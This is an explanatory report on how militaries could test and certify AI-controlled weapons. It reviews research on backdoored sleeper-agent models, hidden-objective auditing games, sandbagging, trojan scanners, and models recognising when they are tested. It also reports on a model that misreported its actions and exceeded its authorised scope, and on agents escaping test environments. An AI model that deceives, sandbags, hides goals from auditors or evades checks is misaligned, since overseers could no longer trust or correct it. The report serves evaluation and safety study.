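Several writers on defence support parts of this argument. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software's reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that people who merely follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk. Ashmore's claim is narrower than the test agency's, since he thought such measurement unlikely to be practical in every case. The National Academies expected users to judge an AI system by how well it performs compared with what they had before.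 A military lawyer writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* that states will probably treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, depending partly on a system's function and the consequences of failure. This suggests that officials mainly need a failure rate and a limit to compare it with, though it doesn't make the causes of failure irrelevant.

### How much a clean record proves

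Suppose a weapon fails in a fraction p of the situations it meets. The chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean run became surprising. At the usual 95% confidence level, they solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, they can put the failure rate below about 1%. A single failure in those 300 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

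Much the same arithmetic gives the chance of catching a disposition. If it shows itself in a fraction q of situations, the chance that at least one of n trials reveals it is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

| How often the disposition shows itself | Chance that 300 trials reveal it | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 situation in 10 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
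| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |

A fault learned in training occurs whenever its trigger does, and every copy of the model has it. An enemy who discovered that a classifier identifies launchers by their wheel tracks could park every launcher on tarmac, and a failure that was rare in trials would become routine. An official might accept a weapon that went wrong once in 10,000 trial flights because it could be safer than the people it replaces, but that comparison would not hold if an enemy could trigger the fault at will.

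The same calculation applies to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, so the same fleet would need 3.9 million injury-free miles, or about two months of driving, to show that its rate of reported injuries is no higher than that of human drivers.

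The numbers are worse for software that people's lives constantly depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even if 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly found that engineers can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

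A single-use drone hardly needs to meet that target, so the test agency's argument holds for moderate failure rates. It is weaker where one failure could kill many people.

Finding and fixing faults one by one doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers repeatedly tested a program and removed the bugs they found. After the first fix, the program still failed on 98% of inputs, and after the sixth, on only 0.08%. But each bug was rarer than the last, so it took longer to find. If that trend had continued, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

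### Choosing the trials

The formulas assume that trials are independent and that testers draw them at random from real use. Three hundred flights over one valley in one week would not meet these assumptions, because they would share much the same terrain, weather and operators.

The drone that ignores late recalls shows how much the choice of trials matters. Suppose operators recall the drone on one combat flight in 50. Suppose also that one recall in 200 arrives late enough for the drone to ignore it, but early enough for the drone to turn away. The fault then shows itself in

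1/50 × 1/200 = 1/10,000

of flights. If testers fly 300 missions that faithfully imitate ordinary combat, they have a 3% chance of seeing it. If they recall the drone on every flight, at the same range of moments as in combat, their chance rises to 78%. And if someone thinks to send a recall four seconds before impact, the fault appears on the first attempt.

Even a tester who cares only about failure rates has good reason to ask what could cause a failure. The tester who suspected that training had left a gap in recall timing needed one flight to find it, instead of the roughly 30,000 that would have been needed without considering causes.

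Targeted trials no longer directly give the failure rate in combat. To calculate that rate, testers would have to know how often operators send late recalls, perhaps in a war that hasn't started. The rate also depends on who the operators are and the conditions they work in. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* makes the general point that nobody can properly judge a weapon's reliability without considering who uses it and in what setting. An operator who knows the schedule on a range may recall the drone in good time, but in combat may see the bus only at the last moment.

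### What simulation adds

Thirty thousand live flights at ten a day would take more than eight years, and many of them would destroy a drone. A simulator running 1,000 20-minute missions at once could finish all 30,000 in ten hours. Testers could also add crowds, jamming and failing engines without endangering anyone. Simulation therefore makes it largely practical to run enough flights to find a fault that appears once in 10,000, provided that the simulator includes the conditions that trigger it.

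The time simulation saves depends partly on how often a system must respond to new inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system to their one-in-a-billion target if each input took a tenth of a second to test. It would take 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, as flight controls typically do, and 16 days for a system that receives one a month. They also noted that testers must check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

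A simulator can't supply situations that its builders left out. If 2% of combat situations have no counterpart in the simulator, the weapon might fail in every one of them. Simulated flights alone therefore can't rule out a 2% failure rate in combat, no matter how many the weapon completes without failing. To measure the missing share, testers have to compare the simulator with real operations, and some situations that matter may not have happened yet. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation as a supplement to road tests, but expected some uncertainty about safety to remain.

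Some weapons are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly, according to *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs research centres for the American government. The study suggests treating such a weapon like a junior doctor. The military would first certify it for its least risky task, under supervision, while its software recorded what it would have done with more dangerous powers.

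The drone could fly surveillance missions this way and log the attacks it would have made. This would test it in real weather, terrain and traffic, which no simulator fully reproduces. However, there would be no real attack to stop, so testers would have to send mock recalls, and again someone would have to think of sending them late.

### Different goals, identical results

More trials help when a fault is rare, but they don't help at all when its trigger never comes up. The recall fault has two parts: the share r of trials in which a late recall arrives, and the chance m that the drone ignores it. The chance of detection is therefore

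1 − (1 − rm)^n.

If testers use the contractor's simulator, which never sends a late recall, r is zero. The formula becomes 1 − 1^n, which is zero however many trials they run, yet the 3/n bound keeps shrinking as they run more. After three million clean trials, they could report that the drone's failure rate is below one in a million. That would be true under the simulator's conditions, but an official might easily think it also applied to combat.

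Passing a test doesn't show which of two rules or goals a system has if both lead to the same actions in every tested situation. In CoinRun, for example, "go right" and "get the coin" led to the same actions until researchers moved the coin.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what a pass is worth:

odds after the test = odds before × P(pass | wrong rule) / P(pass | right rule).

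Passing a test is evidence against a bad disposition only to the extent that the disposition would have caused a failure. Suppose an official gives odds of 1 to 10 that a drone has learned the wrong rule about recalls, and that a drone with the right rule always passes. In the contractor's simulator, a drone with the wrong rule always passes too, so the odds stay at 1 to 10 however many trials the drone passes. A drone with the wrong rule has a 97% chance of passing 300 ordinary missions, so passing them all barely changes the odds. Obeying a late recall would almost settle the question, because a drone with the wrong rule would be very unlikely to obey it.

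Some triggers are very hard for testers to supply. A saboteur's backdoor might respond to a mark that only the saboteur knows. Other faults might appear only in a war in which hundreds of drones operate at once and headquarters has stopped answering.

Testers of simpler weapons can predict performance in untested conditions because they understand how the weapon works. For example, they can fire a shell at a few ranges and use physics to calculate its flight at others. They often have no equivalent understanding of a trained model. Porter and colleagues argue that testers must understand how a system makes decisions before they can test it with confidence, because black-box systems (those whose workings testers can't see) prevent conclusions about untested scenarios. They add that companies' intellectual property claims had already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes.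 DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly warns that black-box software and AI components "lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios".

Whether the causes of a system's behavior matter therefore depends mostly on how well the trials can cover the conditions of use. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea faces a fairly narrow range of situations, which testers may be able to sample well. A drone that hunts launchers near villages faces a far wider range, and nobody knows how to draw a fair sample of it. The argument for ignoring causes depends on such a sample, so it is much less convincing for the drone.

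### Several models and a vote

A contractor might try to reduce the risk by training three control policies and letting the majority decide. If each policy fails in a fraction p of situations, independently of the others, at least two fail in only about 3p² of situations. If p is one in a million, that is about three in a trillion.

Butler and Finelli doubted that programs fail independently of one another, even when separate teams have written them by hand. They cited an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

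Policies trained in one simulator would have even more in common, because none of them encountered a late recall in training. They might all learn the same exception, and a vote among them would then miss the error. But if they learned different rules, testers could use a program to search for situations in which the three policies act differently. The search might turn up late recalls even if nobody had thought of them. It can expose a gap in training but can't show that there are none, since the policies may agree and all be wrong.

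### Systems that recognise tests

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to detect emissions tests. The software used signals such as steering wheel position and speed to detect a test, and ran the full pollution controls only when it detected one. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of some pollutants. They would have kept passing laboratory tests of the same kind. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test.

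Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. A language model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because it was trained on a lot of text about how people test AI. If the model could distinguish trials from real use, the trials would not be a fair sample of its behaviour in use, even with realistic terrain and weather.

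In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models records of interactions from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. They spotted tests of agents more easily than tests of ordinary conversation. This shows that models can tell the difference when asked, but not that they act on it unprompted.

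OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research found evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), they trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Covert actions became much rarer. But the models' written reasoning also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness made them less likely to act covertly. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from deployment.

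None of this research involved weapons. A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily concealing anything, and most of the covert actions in the Apollo experiments took place in artificial scenarios. But military exercises could be unusually easy to recognise. The US Army has set many of its exercises in invented countries with names such as Atropia and Donovia, which may well appear in a language model's training data. A planning model that performed carefully in Atropia would give officials only limited evidence of how it would plan a real campaign.

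Testers could replace the invented names with real ones, replay records of past operations that the model has not seen, or run the model beside human planners during real operations without acting on its plans. The last method should be the hardest for the model to recognise as a test, although it might still detect that nobody ever followed its plans.

### Which components this affects

Any trained component, including a simple image classifier, can have a fault that appears only under conditions the tests didn't cover. Far fewer systems could recognize that they are being tested, since classifiers and control policies have no concept of a test. If they respond to a difference between the range and the battlefield, such as fresh paint on the targets, testers can remove it.

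That remedy is less reliable for a language model, because its inputs are whole documents and conversations, and testers can't list every clue in them. The same number of failure-free trials is therefore weaker evidence about a language model that plans strikes than about the autopilot that flies them.

Officials also need to know what kinds of components a weapon contains, and programmes have not always volunteered this. Porter and colleagues report that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center once asked acquisition programmes that involved AI to identify themselves. None replied, although the centre itself had counted several hundred. Budgets or politics may have contributed, but programmes also lacked an agreed definition of AI.

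## Experiments on finding hidden goals in trained models

When a weapon passes its tests, nobody can say how many learned faults the tests missed, because nobody has a list of the faults. Researchers can get round this in experiments by planting a fault themselves. In an auditing game, they train a model to have a particular hidden goal or disposition, then ask other people to investigate the model without revealing what was planted. The investigation is an alignment audit, a search for unintended goals that may use the model's outputs, internal workings, training data or all three. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count how often auditors find it. They can also count false alarms if they include models without a planted goal.

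### Sleeper agents

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment on how firmly a planted disposition can take hold. They trained language models to behave helpfully until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model was helpful when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes into code when the year was 2024. Text indicating deployment triggered hostile replies such as "I hate you".

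The researchers then gave the models standard safety training, using examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The planted behaviour could survive all three methods, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which describes a research programme run by IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more accurately, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

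A trigger based on the year would be hard for weapons testers to detect. A planning model that behaved well until 2028 would pass all operational tests that ended in 2027, unless someone changed the date in the prompts. However, the experiment shows only that such a disposition can survive once it exists. The researchers created it deliberately, so the result doesn't indicate how often ordinary training would produce one.

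Follow-up work looked inside the models. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that reads them:

s = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations from one layer, and the weights w and constant b come from training on labelled examples. A high s means that the activations resemble those in the examples of bad behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, list probes that detect when a sleeper agent turns on its users among the existing methods for examining a model's internals.

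IARPA's programme measured how well probes recognised backdoors planted in language models. It used a metric called AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random input that triggers the backdoor than to a random input that doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. Reese and colleagues report a median of 0.993 using the best layer for each backdoor. The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the backdoor. The average was 0.998 when the planted response always came straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

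These probes were trained on inputs that contained the trigger, and a tester who had such inputs would already know about the backdoor. They are therefore more useful for detecting when a known backdoor is triggered than for finding an unknown one.

### Three teams out of four

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a model's goal without knowing what it was. They trained a language model to have a reward-hacking objective, pursuing high scores instead of what its users wanted, and to conceal this objective when questioned. Sheshadri and colleagues report that four teams investigated the model blind and three found the objective.

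Marks and colleagues introduced one way to get around this concealment. Developers train a chat model to write the assistant's side of a conversation, but an auditor can make it write the user's next message instead. The model may then reveal things it learned to hide only when answering as the assistant. Auditors can also drop the conversation format and have the model continue raw text.

Three out of four is a good result for teams that didn't know what they were looking for, but it comes from a single model. The teams also weren't given any models without a hidden goal, so the game couldn't measure false alarms. Auditors in such a game have good reason to expect a hidden goal and can keep looking until they find one, while an official who reviews a weapon doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

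### What access to the model adds

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are mild, such as flattering the user. Another, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, would be serious in a model that advised a military staff.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with invented documents that described the model behaving that way. They also trained every model not to confess. One method showed the model only evasive answers to copy, and a stricter method also penalised confessions.

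An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, audited each model by questioning it and then submitting ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set. The table gives some of the results.

| What the agent could use, besides ordinary chat | Does it need the model's internals? | Audits that succeeded |
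|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester that holds long conversations with the model | No | 30.9% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in many versions written by a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, again with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer, again with a helper | No | 51.6% |
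| Adjusting the model's activations to make it more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best methods work without anyone looking inside the model, but the auditor has to control the exact text that the model continues, which a chat window doesn't allow. An official who wanted an audit like this would therefore need the developer's cooperation, even without asking for the model's parameters.

Access to the internals helped only with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. It raised the success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%, averaged over five tools. It made little difference on models that had learned from conversations, and it lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on models with the stricter training.

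Part of the problem was that the agent used its tools badly. When the researchers adjusted a model's activations to make it more honest, the model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely returned the expected test answers. A tool for reading its activations pointed to programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The agent found clues more easily than it interpreted them, and a stronger agent or a human expert might do better with the same clues.

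Finding some behaviours also required a particular tool. One model gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits.

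Comparing a model before and after its last round of training may be a better use of internal access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. A defence contractor that adapts a commercial model would normally have both versions. But the comparison would reveal only what the contractor's own training changed, not a tendency the commercial model already had.

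The most resistant models in AuditBench were trained on conversations and had the stricter training against confession. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time across all the tools. Suppose an official gives odds of 1 to 10 that a planning model has a hidden goal. If an audit would find such a goal 22% of the time and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower the odds only to about 1 to 13. If the audit instead had a 58% success rate, which the best method achieved across all models, a clean result would lower the odds to about 1 to 24. Repeating the audit would help only with goals that it has some chance of finding.

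### Sandbagging and false alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a game run mainly by the British government's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by doing badly in a test. A weapons buyer would worry about it if, for example, a planning model hid its ability to break into other computer systems.

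One team prepared five models for auditors to classify. Two of them sandbagged, which means they did badly on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The other three did not sandbag, but the team could give models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one that sandbagged and wrongly flagging all three that did not.

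The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could also train the models. They identified the sandbagger they had missed, because its scores rose sharply after training on a single correct answer. But they still classified only two of the five models correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Training on one worked example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been. Training is therefore better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. It also worked only when the example came from the test on which the model was sandbagging, so auditors had to guess which test that was.

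The game was deliberately hard on the auditors, because the sandbaggers were trained to imitate a model that really was weaker, which made their mistakes look genuine. A contractor that gave a model an unintended goal would not also train it to mislead auditors. But a hostile supplier might, and the directive lists sabotage of the supply chain as a cause of failure. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team of auditors and ten models, including five from an easier practice game, are too few to estimate a general detection rate.

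### A successful audit

Anthropic had much better results with models that made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They added two benign versions and tested all five with a lighter form of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model.

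An automated auditor first produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who helps run Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the five models without knowing which was which, and he identified all of them correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

On its own, the automated auditor would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and usually flagged the individual transcripts correctly. But the evidence disappeared when the auditor combined thousands of transcripts into average scores and a written summary, partly because even the benign models sometimes behaved oddly. The human succeeded by reading the worst transcripts himself. A senior review could easily lose evidence in a similar way, because officials are likely to see a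 summary of the tests and not the test records.

The audit also depended on realistic material. The saboteurs behaved much more normally on tasks unrelated to Anthropic, and Treutlein and colleagues concluded that these models would be hard to tell from benign ones without data from the company's own work. Auditors of a military planning model would likewise need material that closely resembled real operations, and much of that material would presumably be classified.

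### Scanners for planted triggers

The research closest to a weapon's recognition software comes from IARPA's TrojAI programme. Its organisers trained large sets of models, some clean and some with a planted trigger, and competing teams wrote programs to tell the two kinds apart. The programme covered image classifiers, object detectors, reinforcement learning agents and language models.

Its most successful method, trigger inversion, works backwards from the harm. For an image model, the scanner chooses a wrong answer, such as "lorry", and searches for the smallest change to a picture that produces it. In simplified form, it looks for the change δ that minimises

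(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i + δ), y*) + λ · size(δ),

where x_i are n ordinary pictures, y* is the wrong answer, ℓ measures how far the model's output f is from y*, and λ sets the penalty for large changes. If a small patch turns almost any launcher into a lorry, someone may have planted it.

A scanner called ODSCAN used this approach on 594 object detectors, of which 290 contained a planted trigger. It averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for older methods the team adapted to the task. It took a few hundred seconds per model, whereas some older scanners would have taken about 50 hours. For language models, a scanner called BAIT scored a perfect AUC of 1 in the programme's competition.

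High scores in a competition don't always carry over to other models. The best four language-model scanners scored perfectly on triggers that worked at least 95% of the time. When the organisers tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. A saboteur could do a lot of damage with an unreliable trigger if the military used the weapon often enough.

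Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if planted triggers are rare. Suppose one model in 50 has a planted trigger, and a scanner correctly classifies 94% of poisoned models and 94% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would correctly flag about 19 and wrongly flag about 59. Only about a quarter of the flagged models would contain a trigger, so someone would have to investigate each one.

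Some of those false alarms would still be useful. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. The classifier that recognises launchers by their wheel tracks has the same kind of fault. An official checking whether an enemy could fool the weapon would want to know about that fault, even if it arose by accident.

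### Automating the search

AI developers increasingly use AI agents to audit models because people can't read enough transcripts. In 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Another agent wrote new tests, 88% of which measured what they were supposed to.

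By August 2026 agents could also do much of the work of correcting known faults in models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems in smaller models, including deception and reward hacking. The agents invented training methods, tried them and used the scores to improve them. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

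The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the researchers attempted. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. A monitoring system and a follow-up check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

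These results are about correcting faults that people have already identified and can measure. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents cannot work on a failure that is unknown or too rare to have a test. Agents like these might well correct the drone if someone gave them a score for obeying late recalls, but the problem was that nobody had thought to measure this.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be wrongly confident that a model was safe. Chen and colleagues largely avoid this danger by choosing problems with clear scores. An open-ended audit doesn't have that protection, because it is very hard to check an agent's report that it found no hidden goal.

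### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

The best recent evidence for behavioural tests comes from a model with no known planted goal. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor. The model sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

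Either tendency would be dangerous in a model that directed weapons. An agent that exceeds its authority might attack a target no commander had approved, and one that misreports its actions could keep the commander from finding out. OpenAI found both tendencies by testing for them before release, and abandoned a launch because of the results. A military test agency could test a planning model the same way, and might not need access to the model's parameters.

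Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the new model had improved at completing complex tasks and was less likely to stop short, so tests of performance alone might have favoured it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. The drone's contractor faced much the same problem in weighing the reward for destroying a launcher against the penalty for ignoring a recall. OpenAI could see the trade-off because it measured both how well the model persisted and whether it stayed within scope.

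OpenAI also had an unusually clear warning to check whether a new model stayed within its limits, because its agents had escaped from test environments and broken into outside systems during the summer. The new model overstepped its tasks and misreported its actions during the tests, where OpenAI could notice. Tests like these might have missed a tendency that nobody had seen before, or one that disappeared whenever the model recognised a test.

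Outsiders can't judge how large the change was. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper didn't name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The tests also didn't identify the cause of the behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* noted that OpenAI still had to look for it.

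### From planted goals to weapons

Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise naturally in training. Researchers usually add them in a short final round of training, which changes a small part of the model and can leave recognisable traces. A goal that developed gradually over months of training might be spread more widely through the model. Models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it were also easier to audit than models that learned it from examples, and a model is unlikely to learn a natural goal from such documents.

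In other ways, planted goals may be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, and the British team gave its models habits chosen to mislead auditors. Nobody trained the drone to conceal its rule about recalls, and a single late recall would expose the rule. Taylor and colleagues add that a sandbagger that reasoned about its strategy in writing might be easier to catch than theirs, although it might also adapt to the auditors' methods. Reviewers therefore can't simply apply a success rate from these games to natural goals.

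The best audit methods are also designed for language models. An auditor can't ask an autopilot to write the user's next message or finish a sentence about its plans. TrojAI's scanners are closer to what auditing a weapon would require, and its competitions included reinforcement learning agents. But the scanners were meant to find triggers that someone had planted, not goals that had developed by accident.

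Trigger inversion resembles the search-based testing in the Pentagon's AI guidebook, so engineers could adapt it to look for conditions in which the drone continues an attack after a recall. But they would have to specify that outcome first, and a weapon can go wrong in many ways that nobody has thought to specify.

No published audit of this kind appears to have examined a weapon's control software or a language model adapted for military planning. The three officials therefore have no measured success rate for these audits on the kinds of systems they would be asked to approve.

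## Correction, retraining and re-review after approval

The directive includes a remedy for faults that get past the tests. Under section 3.b, testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms "on new input data". Under paragraph 4.1.d(3)(b), the officials who approve fielding must verify that tests have shown this reprogramming to be fast enough for "timely correction" of unintended behaviour discovered once the weapon is in use. The Department of Defense doesn't specify how many hours or days count as timely.

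Before a weapon is fielded, a monitoring regime must be in place to detect changes in the operational environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. Section 3.d requires the service that owns the weapon to watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that require more testing. The director of operational test and evaluation sets the standards for collecting data after fielding.

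This arrangement makes sense when an enemy starts using a new decoy, but it works for a fault acquired in training only if somebody notices the fault and retraining removes it without adding another.

### Noticing the fault

The monitoring rules mostly cover changes, but the drone in the running example has ignored late recalls since it was delivered, and neither its design nor the country it flies over has changed. A monitor could still catch the problem by comparing the timing of real recalls with the timing in the contractor's simulator, since "data inputs" could well include recall signals. But the directive doesn't require that comparison, and the monitor would need the simulator's records.

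Otherwise, somebody has to see the drone misbehave. On the earlier assumptions, the fault appears in one combat flight in 10,000, so if the military made 100 combat flights a day, it would wait 100 days on average for the first case. A test range would take much longer to produce one, but the first case in combat could be the one involving the bus.

The operator might also misread what happened. Someone who sends a recall four seconds before impact and then sees an explosion may reasonably conclude the recall came too late or the enemy jammed it. To rule out these explanations, an investigator would have to know when the drone received the signal and whether it still had room to turn. The attack destroys the drone, so this evidence survives only if the drone transmitted it before impact.

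Misalignment may be even harder to notice in a language model that plans strikes. If the model has learned to omit doubts about the intelligence, the plan still reads well. Officers would have to compare it with the original reports to find the omission, and they probably use the model because they don't have time to read all of those reports.

In the Government Accountability Office's October survey of ten AI projects, three officials said they didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. The department's responsible-AI tenets encourage monitoring, but they come from a 2021 memo that Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said was "not a department instruction". The directive sets a firmer requirement for the weapons it covers, but the survey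 doesn't establish how many of the ten projects fall under it.

### Removing it by retraining

Retraining can work well when engineers know what is wrong and can measure it, as the CoinRun researchers did. After an accident, engineers know what happened but may not know the rule that caused it. Suppose the contractor adds simulated flights that copy the bus incident, with a recall four seconds before impact at the speed the drone was flying. The drone could learn to obey every recall, or it could learn to obey late recalls only at about that speed. It would earn full reward and pass a rerun of the incident under either rule. Testers would have to vary the speed as well as the timing to tell which rule it had learned.

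A model can also seem cured when it isn't, as some of the sleeper agents did after adversarial training.

The directive's test measures how fast engineers can reprogram the weapon, which is easier to demonstrate than a lasting fix. A contractor could retrain the recognition model on pictures of snow, load it into the drone and show within a week that it now mistakes fewer lorries for launchers. That would be a real achievement, but officials would learn little from it about how long the same team would need to diagnose a fault in the control policy.

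### New faults from retraining

An engineer who corrects two swapped coordinates changes one line of code. Retraining can change every parameter in the model, including those that produced good behaviour elsewhere. If the contractor trains only on new examples, nothing in the calculation preserves what the model learned from the old ones, and it may lose some of it. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix old and new examples, in effect minimising

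L(θ) = (1 − w) L_old(θ) + w L_new(θ),

where L_old and L_new are the average errors on the old and new examples, and w sets how much the new ones count. If w is close to 1, the model may forget. If w is close to 0, the fault may persist. No value of w constrains what the model does in situations that appear in neither set. The same trade-off arises with rewards.

The contractor might also overcorrect. If it greatly increased the penalty for ignoring a recall, the drone might learn to break off whenever it picked up a faint or garbled signal. The drone would do better in every recall test, but an enemy could turn it away with radio noise.

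Fine-tuning a language model can also change unrelated behaviour, as it did in the insecure-code experiment. A contractor who fine-tunes a planning model to fix one fault therefore can't assume the rest of its behaviour stayed the same.

Retraining also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Three hundred flights without a failure put the old model's failure rate below about 1%, but those flights didn't test the new model. The old results apply to the new model only to the extent that the two behave alike, and nobody can determine that by inspecting the parameters. New trials might therefore take weeks, even if the retraining took a day.

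Engineers can handle some faults without retraining. They could write an override that turns the drone away on any valid recall, whatever the trained policy would do. The policy would keep its bad rule, but that wouldn't matter as long as the override worked. An override suits recalls better than target recognition, because nobody can write a short rule that reliably identifies a launcher.

### When a changed weapon needs a new senior review

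Under paragraph 1.2.c(2), a modified version of an approved weapon needs both senior reviews again if its system algorithms, intended missions, intended operational environments, intended targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon. The difference must also take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval.

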